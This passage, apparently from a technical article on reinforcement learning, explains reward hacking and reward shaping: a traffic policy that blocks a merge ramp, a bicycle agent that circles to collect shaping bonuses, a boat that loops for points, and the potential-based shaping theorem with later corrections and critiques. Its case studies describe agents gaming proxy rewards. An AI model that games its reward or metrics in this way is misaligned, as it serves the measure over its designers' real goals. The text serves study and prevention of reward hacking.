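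The table gives the true reward in the traffic task, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five training runs using the best penalty weight for each method.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2,280 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57,380 |
| Trained on the proxy, penalty on actions | −1,290 |
| Trained on the proxy, penalty on situations and actions | −1,150 |
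| Trained on the true reward | −930 |

Without a penalty, the trained policy did about 25 times worse than the reference policy. With the new penalty, it closed about five-sixths of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The penalty on actions did nearly as well, so the traffic result supports staying close to a reference policy much more strongly than it supports this way of measuring closeness. A version that compared situations but not actions barely improved on the reference policy, scoring −2,180. The new penalty had a clearer advantage in the insulin task, where penalising actions did not improve on the reference policy.

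The method depends on a decent reference policy. If the reference policy often blocks the ramp, blocking carries little penalty, and under the definition a bad policy is not hacking as long as it does no worse than the reference. A reference policy can also be too conventional. On Interstate 24, the useful controllers left much larger gaps than the simulated human drivers. A penalty for departing from human driving would discourage gaps that absorb traffic waves as well as gaps that only waste road space.

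### Later tests of the penalty

In the theory, the strength of the penalty depends on r, which designers cannot measure without knowing the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng object in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) that the original experiments used the true reward to choose the best penalty weight, which would not be possible in practice.

They also found that the trained traffic policy still entered situations that the reference policy never did, where the proof does not apply. It spent only about 0.04% of its time in them, but even a brief visit can matter if the true reward there is very low. They traced the problem to a second network, which the method trains to tell the two policies' behaviour apart so that it can estimate how they spend their time. That network had received too little training. Training it more thoroughly halved the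 time spent in these situations but also lowered the true reward.

Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that maximises the result under the worst of all possible true rewards whose correlation with the proxy is r. This leads to a similar penalty with a different strength. In their traffic test, the original method scored −666 on the true reward chosen for the experiment, better than the new method's −750 and the reference policy's −1,004. The new method did far better under the worst-case reward and spent no measurable time in unfamiliar situations. Which method is preferable depends on how far designers trust their guess about the true reward. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, who report a different score for the reference policy.

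Both methods can fail if r is set wrongly. When Liu and colleagues set r to 0.1 in the traffic task, the original method scored −1,064 and the new one −1,428. Both scores are worse than the reference policy's, so both results meet the definition of reward hacking that the methods were meant to prevent.

They also looked for the weighting of speed, acceleration and headway (following distance) that would make each trained policy look worst. For most policies, headway received the largest weight, so they conclude that it is the part of the traffic reward most exposed to hacking. The result shows only that the policies would do badly if the true objective placed much more weight on spacing than the proxy did, not whether the cars' gaps were too long or too short.

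Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, make the broader criticism that keeping an agent near a safe reference policy also limits legitimate improvement. Their method needs no reference policy. The agent first learns to predict rewards from a set of experiences free of hacking. When a later experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent simulates a short period of training with that experience and another without it. It then scores both resulting policies using its current predictions, and discards the experience if including it gives the lower score.

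The method prevented hacking in four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, while performance on the true objective kept improving. Opryshko and colleagues did not test it on traffic, and it might not catch a car blocking a ramp. Most of their tasks contain a false source of reward, such as a hidden button or a faulty sensor, that is absent from the early experiences. But at the merge, average speed rises predictably when the ramp car stops. An agent that had learned to predict the proxy from ordinary merging could also predict a high reward for stopping, and would then not reject the experience.

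## The bicycle that rode in circles, and potential-based shaping

At the simulated merge, the reward was a poor measure of the true objective. A shaping reward can cause similar trouble even when the objective is sound. In the best-known case, researchers gave an agent extra reward for steering a simulated bicycle towards a distant goal, and it learned to ride in circles near the starting point. A year later, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed which extra rewards can never change the best policy.

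### Learning to balance and to steer

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training an agent to keep a bicycle upright and then to ride it to a goal. Balancing needed no shaping reward. According to *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") (Randløv, 1998), the agent observed the bicycle's lean, how the lean was changing, and the position and movement of the handlebars. It could turn the handlebars or shift the rider's weight, and its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. On average, agents fell about 500 times before they could balance for 1,000 seconds.

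A penalty for falling works because an untrained rider falls within seconds and gets plenty of feedback. But the goal was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), and a rider who steers more or less at random will almost never reach it. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal.

The first experiments did not penalise the agent for riding away. As a result, it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to the experimenters' account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the later theorem.

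Suppose the agent earns one point for every metre it gets closer to the goal and loses none for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer during half of each lap and 60 metres farther away during the other half, so it earns 60 points per lap. After 17 laps it is back where it started but has earned 1,020 points, more than the 1,000 it would earn by riding straight to the goal.

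Later accounts often change where the bicycle circled. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) and *ELLA* (2021), a paper on a method for training agents to follow instructions, both describe it as circling the goal. A perfect circle around the goal would earn no shaping reward, because the bicycle would never get closer.

The bonus for touching the ball gives Murphy's football-playing agent the same kind of loophole. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* also describes a boat-racing agent that Amodei and Clark of OpenAI wrote about in 2016. The boat went in circles, hitting the same targets again and again, and never finished the lap. The agent's designers had used the game's own score as the reward, taking it as a proxy for doing well in the race, and had not added a shaping reward.

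### A loop that earns more than arriving

In a smaller example, an agent travels on a square grid of streets to a goal two blocks east and two blocks north of its start. The shortest route takes four steps. Reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the episode. To help the agent learn, the designers add a bonus of 1 for each step toward the goal and nothing for each step away from it.

The agent can also circle a single block by riding east, north, west and south. The first two steps bring it nearer the goal and earn a bonus of 1 each, and the last two return it to the start and earn 0. Without discounting, each lap earns 2, while riding to the goal earns 14 (4 in bonuses plus 10 for arriving). After eight laps the agent has earned 16, and it can keep circling indefinitely.

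With a discount factor of 0.99, the two returns are

arriving: 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 + (0.97 × 10) = 13.6

looping: (1 + 0.99) × (1 + 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + …) = 50.5

Raising the arrival reward to 50 would make arriving the better choice. But with a discount factor of 0.999, looping earns about 500, so 50 would be far too little.

An agent that discounts future rewards more heavily behaves better. At a discount factor of 0.9, looping earns 5.5 and arriving earns 10.7. Looping earns more only when the discount factor is above about 0.96.

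The usual explanation of the bicycle, that circling earned more reward than riding to the goal, holds only if the discount factor is high enough. Per metre ridden, going straight to the goal earns about three times as much reward for getting closer as circling does. Circling's only advantage is that it never has to stop. If the bicycle travels at 5 metres per second and the agent acts ten times a second, the straight ride takes 2,000 steps, and circling earns more only if the discount factor is above about 0.9998. With a lower discount factor, riding straight would have been the better policy even under the flawed reward, and the circling would have been a training failure. The agent had only just learned to balance, and a steady circle may have been easier to find than a straight course.

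### Paying each bonus once

One way to stop an agent from collecting a bonus repeatedly is to give the bonus only once. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent moves through a network of street-level photographs and counts as having arrived once it is within 100 metres of its goal. The designers added early rewards that start at 200 metres and increase as the agent gets closer. At 150 metres, for example, it receives half the reward for arriving. To stop the agent from lingering near the goal, they gave the early reward at most once at each point in the network, and only when the distance was decreasing.

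This prevents loops, but a longer route can pass more points and so earn slightly more reward. The researchers acknowledge this and reported only the rewards for arriving, so detours did not raise the agent's published scores.

*ELLA* uses a stricter version. The agent gets a bonus for completing simple tasks that help with a more complicated instruction, but only once per episode for each task. If the agent carries out the whole instruction, *ELLA* subtracts the bonuses at the last step, so a successful run has the same return as it would without shaping.

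Both methods reward the agent for doing something that designers expect to be useful. In their standard textbook, quoted in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Sutton and Barto advise against this because the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how. That advice is hard to follow when the agent never reaches the goal by itself. Ng and colleagues offer a method that lets designers give the agent as much guidance as they like without changing which behaviour is optimal.

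### The potential function

The designers begin by giving every state a number, its *potential*, written Φ(s). A higher potential means that they think the state is more promising. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal, so that it rises from −1,000 at the start to 0 at the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

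where γ is the discount factor of the task. The agent earns roughly what it gains in potential and pays back roughly what it loses.

A designer could instead give the agent Φ(s) as a reward at every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this direct method, which rewards the agent for being in a good state, with the potential-based method, which rewards it for getting to a better state. If potentials are positive, an agent can keep collecting the direct reward by staying where it is.

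To find out what F adds to the return, take a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, and discount each shaping reward back to the start:

first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

…

last step: γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)

The first term in each line cancels the second term in the next. For example, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second step takes it away. Only two terms survive:

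total shaping reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run ends in a state whose potential is zero, the term with s_T disappears. If the run never ends, the term shrinks towards zero because γᵀ does, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within some limit. Either way,

return with shaping = original return − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the starting state does not depend on what the agent does. Every policy that starts there therefore gains or loses the same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies and the differences between them unchanged. The cancellation happens along every path, so it also holds on average when chance plays a part. It holds even if the designers don't know how the environment works or choose potentials that aren't sensible.

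The same reasoning applies from any later state s. Shaping changes the return of every action available at s by −Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

The guarantee can fail if the potential is not zero at the end of an episode, because this can change the ranking of policies. Even when it holds, it only preserves the ranking under the original reward, which may not match what the designers want.

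### The loop with a potential

In the grid town, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the goal, so that it rises from −4 at the start to 0 at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, one lap around the block earns the following shaping rewards.

| Step | Distance to goal | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 4 to 3 | 1.03 | 1.030 |
| North | 3 to 2 | 1.02 | 1.010 |
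| West | 2 to 3 | −0.97 | −0.951 |
| South | 3 to 4 | −0.96 | −0.931 |

The lap earns about 0.16 in total. If the agent keeps looping, discounting makes each lap count for less than the one before, and the sum approaches 4. Riding straight to the goal earns shaping rewards of 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, which also come to exactly 4 after discounting. Shaping therefore adds 4 to the value of both policies, from 9.7 to 13.7 for reaching the goal and from 0 to 4 for looping.

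People often explain the theorem by saying that a loop always earns zero. *Shaping Advice In Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, describes the total potential from any state back to the same state as always equal to zero. That is correct without discounting. With discounting, a loop of k steps that begins and ends at s earns

(γᵏ − 1) × Φ(s)

This is zero only if Φ(s) is zero. The loop in the grid town gives a small positive total because the potential at the start is negative. If the potential there were 4 instead of −4, the total would be −0.16.

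The profit from a lap does no harm because the lap also delays later rewards. At the start, the agent can expect shaping rewards worth 4 whatever it does. After a lap, it can expect the same rewards again, but they come four steps later and are worth only 3.84 when discounted. The 0.16 it gained from the lap makes up the difference, so the total is still 4.

### Why the discount factor belongs in the formula

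Designers may leave out γ and use the reward Φ(s′) − Φ(s) because it is easier to explain, with 1 for a step nearer and −1 for a step away. This is harmless in the grid town, but elsewhere it can give the agent an incentive to settle in a place that has a high potential and no other value.

Suppose the potential is 0 at the start and 100 at a junction one step away. Without γ, the agent earns 100 by moving to the junction, earns nothing more by waiting there, and keeps the 100 as long as it stays. If finishing the task earns only 10, waiting at the junction is the better policy.

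With a γ of 0.99, moving to the junction earns 99. Each step of waiting then loses 1 (0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1). If the agent stays forever, these losses add up to exactly 99 after discounting. Moving to the junction and waiting there forever therefore earns nothing in total, as it did before the designers added the potential.

The cancellation also depends on using the same potential when the agent enters a state and when it leaves. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the established guarantee covers a potential that stays fixed, whereas many current methods revise their guidance during training. Suppose the designers add 5 when the agent enters a junction, then raise the junction's potential to 8 and subtract 8 when the agent leaves. The agent loses 3 for no reason connected with the task. To keep the terms cancelling,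 the designers have to subtract the original 5, even though it is out of date.

### When other bonuses are safe

Ng and colleagues also prove the converse result that, for any bonus without the potential-based form, there is some environment and original reward for which the bonus makes a worse policy score highest. This does not mean that such a bonus spoils every task.

For example, suppose two routes connect the same two places in the same number of steps, and a bonus adds a total of 3 on the first route and 2 on the second. A potential-based bonus would add the same total on both, because that total depends only on the endpoints and the number of steps. If the original reward is 0.5 for the second route and 0 for the first, the agent should take the second. But with the bonus, it earns 3 on the first route and only 2.5 on the second.

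If the original reward for the second route were 5, the same bonus would do no harm, but the designers would have to know this in advance. *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, states that potential-based shaping is the only safe form if the environment's rules for moving between states could be anything.

The bonus that fails in the grid town is safe in some other towns. If every street is one-way and leads nearer to the goal, all routes take four steps and earn the same four bonuses, so the bonuses cannot change the ranking of the routes. If one street is two-way, the agent can go back and forth along it and collect a bonus on every second step.

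The bonus that Hu and colleagues gave for corrective pushes in the pole-balancing task was also harmless, although it lacked the potential-based form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem to such cases by working out every change to a reward that preserves the best policies in a given task. Designers who understand their environment thoroughly therefore have more freedom than the original theorem gives them. Few designers understand traffic that well, because the effect of one car's braking may depend on hundreds of other drivers.

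### How a potential speeds up learning

Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged is useful only if it also helps the agent find that policy. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance or subgoals can substantially reduce learning time.

The ideal potential for a state is the highest average return the agent can obtain from it. In the grid town without a bonus, that is 9.70 at the start, 9.80 after one step towards the goal, 9.90 after two and 10 after three. With these potentials, each step on a shortest route has a total reward of exactly zero, including the last, where the reward of 10 cancels the potential of 10. A step in the wrong direction has a negative reward. For example, turning back when two steps from the goal earns 0.99 × 9.80 − 9.90, or about −0.20. The agent can therefore recognise a mistake immediately, without looking ahead.

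If designers knew these numbers, they would not need to train the agent, but a rough guess can still help. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of the pole on the cart, where a potential that falls as the pole tilts gives the agent evidence that tilting is bad before the penalty for a fall has spread back through its estimates. According to the slides, a badly chosen potential sends the agent to explore the wrong places and slows its learning, but the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same.

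Experimental results for shaping are mixed. *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (2021) reports that, on a five-by-five grid, an agent with shaping took somewhat longer to learn but reached a significantly higher average return. Without shaping, the agent rarely followed the particular path needed to earn any reward. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* notes that later agents learned the bicycle task without any shaping, so better training methods can sometimes replace it.

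### The same potential, shifted by a constant

Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the usefulness of a potential also depends on the agent's initial estimates of return. They use Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. The agent usually picks the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally tries another at random.

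All the estimates begin at the same number. After the agent tries an action for the first time, its estimate rises above those of the untried actions only if

reward, including shaping > (1 − γ) × starting estimate

Their test used a 25-by-25 grid, with the agent starting in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. They gave the agent the ideal potential, so the correct actions always had a total reward of zero and the others had a negative total. Even so, when the estimates began at 1 or at −1, the agent failed to settle on a good route within 100,000 training steps.

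The inequality explains both failures. Suppose γ is 0.99. If the estimates start at 1, an action needs a reward above 0.01 to look promising. The correct actions earn zero, so the agent lowers its estimate of everything it tries and moves on to something else. If the estimates start at −1, any reward above −0.01 is enough. Some wrong actions pass this test, and the agent may then repeat whichever one it tried first.

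Starting at zero worked much better, although the agent's performance took many more steps to stabilise. The best results came from a starting estimate that was slightly pessimistic about the correct actions. The article gives this estimate as 0.01, but a minus sign is probably missing, because correct actions earned a reward of zero and a pessimistic estimate would have to be below that.

Choosing the starting estimates is easy when the agent keeps them in a table. It is much harder when a neural network produces them. Müller and Kudenko therefore leave the estimates alone and add a constant to the potential:

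shifted potential = Φ(s) + b ÷ (γ − 1)

The constant does not change which states the designers prefer, but it adds b to the shaping reward at every step except the last. With a γ of 0.99, lowering every potential by 1 adds 0.01 to each step. This would help the agent whose estimates started at 1, because the reward for correct actions would then be 0.01, which just reaches the threshold. Lowering the potentials by 1.2 would raise that reward slightly above the threshold.

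This works because of an equivalence that Wiewiora had proved earlier. Shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect on learning as adding each state's potential to the agent's starting estimates and then training it on the original reward. Shifting the potential by a constant therefore makes all the starting estimates more optimistic or more pessimistic. Training eventually corrects these estimates, which is another way to see why they do not affect the best policy.

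Multiplying the potential by a constant cannot achieve the same result. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 and the state just before it has a potential of 5. If the estimates start at zero, the agent's first arrival earns 1 − 5, or −4, and it will avoid the goal for a while. Müller and Kudenko show that in tasks of this kind the potentials must not vary by more than the difference between the goal reward and the reward for an ordinary step. Here that difference is 1.

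The potential must stay at zero in states that end the episode, so the constant shift does not cancel on the last step. In the example with potentials lowered by 1, the agent receives an extra reward of 1 the first time it ends an episode, whether it has reached the goal or fallen into a hole. It may then spend its early training looking for any way to finish. If the constant has the opposite sign, the agent may avoid finishing. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the method less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where it matters which ending the agent reaches.

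Potentials that change smoothly with distance can also reward moving away from the goal, and the bicycle would have had this problem. Suppose the potential is minus the distance in metres, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the bicycle is 500 metres from the goal and covers half a metre per step. Riding towards the goal earns 0.99 × (−499.5) + 500, which is about 5.5. Riding directly away earns about 4.5. If the agent's value estimates start at zero, both directions turn out better than estimated on the first attempt, so an agent that happens to ride away first has a reason to do it again.

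Adding 1,000 to the potential everywhere except at the goal makes both rewards negative, at about −4.5 and −5.5, so the agent would at first be discouraged from riding in either direction. A discount factor closer to 1 makes the reward positive for riding towards the goal and negative for riding away. At 0.9999, with the 1,000 still added, the two rewards are 0.45 and −0.55.

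## What potential-based shaping cannot fix

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it helps only designers who already want that policy. Under the Interstate 24 designers' early rewards, controllers did well by leaving very large gaps. The designers wanted a different policy to be best, so they added a time-gap penalty. A potential-based version of that penalty could not have changed which policy was best.

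### The gap penalty as a potential

The published penalty subtracts 0.005 times the time gap from the reward at every 0.1-second step. A potential-based version gives each state a potential of −0.005 times the time gap and rewards the car only for changes in that potential.

Suppose a controlled car travels at a steady 6 metres per second, 12 metres behind its leader, which is a time gap of 2 seconds. The leader drives at 9 metres per second for 36 seconds and then slows to 6. The gap grows to 120 metres, or 20 seconds, the most the override rule allows at this speed. The table compares, without discounting, this car with one that keeps a 2-second gap throughout.

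| | Keeps a 2-second gap | Drifts to a 20-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step penalty, first 36 seconds | 3.6 | 19.8 |
| Per-step penalty, each further minute | 6 | 60 |
| Potential, first 36 seconds | 0 | 0.09 |
| Potential, each further minute | 0 | 0 |
| Potential, if the gap closes again | 0 | 0.09 refunded |

The car loses reward at every step it stays far back under the per-step penalty, whereas under the potential it loses 0.09 once and regains it if it closes the gap.

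A larger potential does not help. If the designers multiply it by 1,000, the potential is −10 at a 2-second gap and −100 at 20 seconds, so drifting back reduces the reward by about 90. But with a discount factor of 0.999, a car that stays 20 seconds behind then receives 0.999 × (−100) + 100, or 0.1, at every step, the same amount that the original penalty subtracts for that gap. After discounting to the start, these rewards offset the loss from drifting back, so both cars receive a total of 10 from shaping.

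The same thing happens to a parked car. In the earlier invented example, parking scored −0.1 for fuel and driving scored −0.5, and a reward of 1 for reaching the end of the road made driving the better policy. If the potential instead rises from −1 at the start of the road to 0 at the end, the driving car gains 1 along the way. The parked car gains the same 1 when the run ends, because its potential must then go from −1 to 0. Parking scores 0.9 and driving scores 0.5, so parking is still better by 0.4.

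In an August 2026 review, Bahrpeyma says that potential-based shaping assumes the task reward is already known and is the correct objective. The Interstate 24 gap penalty worked because it changed the objective. If the objective were fuel alone, the penalty would be a bad shaping reward, because it steers the car away from the policy that saves the most fuel.

Once the designers have chosen an objective that includes the gap penalty, a potential could still help the car learn to meet it. For example, they could give a higher potential to states where the car has enough spare distance to absorb the next wave. The car would then get some credit for building up that distance before the wave arrives. If the designers misjudge how much distance is enough, the best policy stays the same.

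### Potentials at the end of an episode

The guarantee can fail when a run ends in a state with nonzero potential, because no later step subtracts the potential the agent gained by entering that state. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one of two ways, with rewards of 10 and 8, and the designers give a potential of 5 to the state where the less valuable ending takes place. Without discounting, and with a potential of 0 at the start and at the other ending, the totals are 10 and 13, so the agent now gets more reward by choosing the worse ending.

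Grzes (2017) analysed this problem in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode. Bahrpeyma adds that designers have to impose this rule themselves when the agent learns its potential from experience, because the learning process does not ensure it.

The Interstate 24 controllers trained on runs of 50 seconds, or 500 steps, which ended wherever the car was. With the larger of the two potentials above and a discount factor of 0.999, a car 20 seconds behind at the cut-off would lose about 61 from the final potential, while a car 2 seconds behind would lose about 6. By the earlier estimate, a car could save about 0.10 per step by stopping, or 39 over the run after discounting, which is less than the difference of 55 between the two losses.

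A designer who forgot to set the final potential to zero might therefore see shorter gaps and wrongly conclude that potential-based shaping had solved the problem. The car would lose reward only for its gap at the fiftieth second, so it could stay far back for most of the run and catch up just before the end. On a longer drive, the same mistake would have less effect, because discounting would shrink the final potential to less than 1% of its value after 500 seconds.

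Setting the potential to zero at a time limit is correct only if the training method treats the limit as the end of the run. Some methods treat it as an interruption and add an estimate of the reward that the car would have earned by driving on. That estimate already includes later shaping rewards. The designers should then leave the potential as it is, because setting it to zero would subtract it twice.

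### A head start for the agent's estimates

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for agents that keep their estimates of return in a table, an agent with shaping whose estimates all start at zero is equivalent to one without shaping whose estimates start at the potential of each state. This equivalence also limits what anyone can expect from shaping.

Suppose both agents move from a state with a potential of 2 to a state with a potential of 3, the original reward is zero and the discount factor is 0.9. The shaped agent, whose estimates are both 0, receives 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, so its estimate for the first state was 0.7 too low. The other agent receives nothing, but its estimate for the first state was 2 and its discounted estimate for the second is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so its first estimate was also 0.7 too low. If each agent corrects half of its error, the shaped agent's estimate rises from 0 to 0.35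 and the other's from 2 to 2.35.

The two estimates still differ by exactly 2, the potential of the state, and will keep differing by that amount if both agents go through the same experiences. The difference is the same for every action in that state, so both agents prefer the same action. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks, or to agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of an estimate.

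For an agent that stores its estimates in a table, a potential therefore has no effect that the designers could not get by setting the table's starting values. At best, those values are already correct and the agent has nothing to learn. If the potential is wrong, experience gradually corrects the estimates. With a learning rate of 0.1, the starting value makes up only 0.5% of an estimate after 50 updates, although traces of it can last longer in the estimates for neighbouring states. A potential that favours short gaps would make the agent initially expect long gaps to turn out badly, but if the reward depended only on fuel, the agent would eventually learn otherwise.

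How much a head start helps depends on the potential. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015), in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, point out that both the idea behind a potential and its scale matter. If the scale is too small, the potential makes no difference, and if it is too large, it distracts the agent from the original reward. Finding the right scale usually takes extra training runs, which use up some of the time shaping was supposed to save.

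They therefore trained many learners at once from the same experience, each with a different potential or scale, and let the learners vote on the best action. One test was the mountain car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine must climb a hill. They deliberately included a potential that rewards progress towards the goal, which is flawed because the car must first back away from the goal to gain momentum. The vote did better than any learner with a single potential, and a vote across a wide range of scales did at least as well as one with carefully tuned scales.

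The potentials must have helped by spreading information about rewards through the estimates more quickly, since the car chose its actions at random while learning and could not have been steered to better places. Harutyunyan and colleagues also say that the vote preserves the best policy because each learner does. That holds once every learner has found the best policy, but it isn't guaranteed for a vote taken earlier.

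Laud and DeJong, whose work Bahrpeyma summarises, measure a task's difficulty by its reward horizon, the number of decisions between an action and a reward that shows whether the action was good. Shaping can shorten this horizon. They show that when it is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical part of the task instead of the whole. In traffic, the horizon can be hundreds of steps, so there is plenty of room to shorten it, but doing so requires a potential that predicts how a wave will develop.

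### When training stops short of the best policy

The theorem describes the policy that an agent would find if training were perfect. Real training ends early or settles on a worse policy, and the theorem does not determine which one. An agent trained with shaping and one trained without it may have the same best policy, yet neither may reach it. After the same amount of training, the shaped agent could be better or worse than the unshaped one.

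Bahrpeyma cites 2023 work by Gupta and others that found that potential-based shaping substantially harmed performance in some settings. This does not contradict the theorem, which does not guarantee how quickly an agent learns. Suppose a potential leads a car towards a street that is usually a shortcut but is closed today. The car can still learn to take the open route if it tries that route often enough. But if training ends after 1,000 attempts and the car has used 900 of them on the closed street, it may do worse than a car that explored at random.

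Potential-based shaping also cannot remove local optima, which can trap policy gradient methods like those the Interstate 24 designers used. It adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so the same small adjustments improve a policy with or without shaping. If parking is a local optimum under the original reward, it is still one with shaping.

Shaping may nevertheless help such an agent in practice. The agent has to estimate a policy's true return from a limited number of runs, often using a network that predicts later rewards. Earlier feedback can make these estimates more accurate, or push them in a useful direction before the network has learned to predict well. It can also push them in a harmful direction. The theorem does not cover either effect.

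The guarantee is also weaker when several cars learn at once. Shaping then preserves the task's *Nash equilibria*, combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. When two cars meet at a merge, if one always goes first, the other does best to wait. Ramp car first and highway car first are therefore both equilibria, with or without shaping, but one may hold up much more traffic than the other. Shaping could influence which one the cars settle into.

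### Potentials for actions and changing potentials

An ordinary potential can favour a state but cannot recommend a particular action within it. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore proposed potentials that depend on the action as well:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a is the current action and a′ is the next one. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that an agent trained this way must also choose its actions differently. Shaping lowers each action's value by that action's potential, so the reduction differs between actions.

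For example, suppose that keeping the current gap is worth 10 and dropping back is worth 9. To recommend keeping the gap, the designers give that action a potential of 3 and dropping back a potential of 0. After training with shaping, the actions' learned values are 7 and 9. An agent that picked the higher value would drop back, against the designers' recommendation. To choose correctly, the agent must first add the potentials back, which restores the original values of 10 and 9.

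Designers may also want a potential to change during training, perhaps because the agent's own estimates improve or it needs less guidance. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe under the same conditions as a fixed potential, provided that when the agent leaves a state, the shaping reward subtracts the potential that state had when the agent arrived.

Designers can easily break this rule when they fade out a shaping reward. The obvious way is to multiply the reward by a weight that falls over time. Suppose the potential is 10 at a junction and 0 elsewhere, there is no discounting, and the weight falls from 1 to 0.5 while the agent is at the junction. The agent gains 10 by arriving and loses only 5 by leaving, so it makes a profit of 5 without achieving anything. The designers should instead multiply the potential by the weight, and subtract the weighted potential that the agent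 received on arrival:

F = γ × (new weight) × Φ(s′) − (old weight) × Φ(s)

The agent then gains 10 and loses 10. Bahrpeyma notes that the fading methods in the review do not follow this formula.

Many modern algorithms store past experiences and learn from them repeatedly. If the potential has changed since an experience was stored, the designers can keep the old shaping reward or recalculate it. If they keep the old one, the shaping rewards still cancel along the original path, but the agent learns from a mixture of rewards based on different potentials. If they recalculate it using the current potential for both states, each batch is consistent, but the agent's problem changes whenever the potential does. Updating the potential for only one of the two states breaks the guarantee. Bahrpeyma found no controlled comparison of these choices.

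### Turning advice into a potential

People often find it easier to reward an action directly than to design a potential. For instance, a trainer might want to give a car one point whenever it closes a gap. In another 2015 paper, Harutyunyan and others proposed *dynamic potential-based advice*, a method that would automatically convert any such advice into a potential.

The agent learns a second set of estimates alongside its estimates of return. These predict how much advice reward is still to come, with the sign reversed, and they serve as the potential Φ(s, a). Once they are accurate, they satisfy

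Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging the terms gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice. The left side is the shaping reward, so the agent ends up receiving exactly the reward the trainer wanted to give. The 2015 paper claimed that this would not change the best policy if the potential started at zero everywhere, and that the agent would not need to add potentials back when choosing an action.

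Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, show that this claim is wrong. The shaping rewards from any moment onwards add up to minus the potential at that moment, so the agent has to add back the current potential. The original proof instead used the starting potential, which was zero.

Suppose a car earns 0.5 per step by holding its gap and nothing by dropping back. A mistaken trainer gives 1 for every step spent dropping back. With a discount factor of 0.9, the potential for a car that always drops back settles at −10, and the shaping reward is 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 per step. Dropping back now earns more than holding the gap, so the advice has changed the best policy.

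Adding back the current potential solves this. Holding the gap for one step and then resuming dropping back has a shaped value of 9.5 and a potential of −9, which sum to 0.5. Dropping back immediately has a shaped value of 10 and a potential of −10, which sum to 0. The agent therefore correctly prefers to hold the gap.

In the experiments of Behboudian and colleagues, the corrected method kept the best policy but no longer helped the agent learn faster from good advice. This is not very surprising, because the agent subtracts the advice again before it makes each choice.

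The mistake went unnoticed for five years partly because exposing it required giving the agent bad advice, and the original experiments used only good advice. In one of them, an agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the advice rewarded it for moving right or down. Behboudian and colleagues repeated this test and a pole-balancing test, and again found that the original method sped up learning.

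They proposed a simpler method, *policy invariant explicit shaping*, in which the agent learns its estimates of return from the original reward alone. The advice affects only which action the agent picks, and its influence gradually falls to zero. Good advice helps early in training, when the agent knows least, while bad advice wastes some time but does not affect the final policy. In their experiments, the agent learned faster with useful advice and still reached the best policy when the advice was misleading.

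Marom and Rosman's *Belief Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* lets advice fade as the agent gathers evidence. The designers state what they believe the reward to be, and the agent combines this belief with the rewards it observes. Suppose they believe that a long gap carries a penalty of 1, and give this belief the weight of ten observations. If the agent then observes a penalty of zero 90 times, its estimate falls to 0.1. The prior belief eventually has almost no effect, and under suitable conditions the agent still learns the best policy for the original reward.

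In the gap problem, either method would eventually return the car to the policy that is best under the fuel reward. If a trainer advised the car to stay close, it would do so for a while, then gradually return to that policy as the advice faded.

### Bonuses for exploring

Related work tries to stop exploration bonuses from changing the best policy. Designers often use these bonuses to reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, and reduce them as the situations become familiar. A bonus can change the best policy because the agent may get more reward by looking for novelty than by finishing its task.

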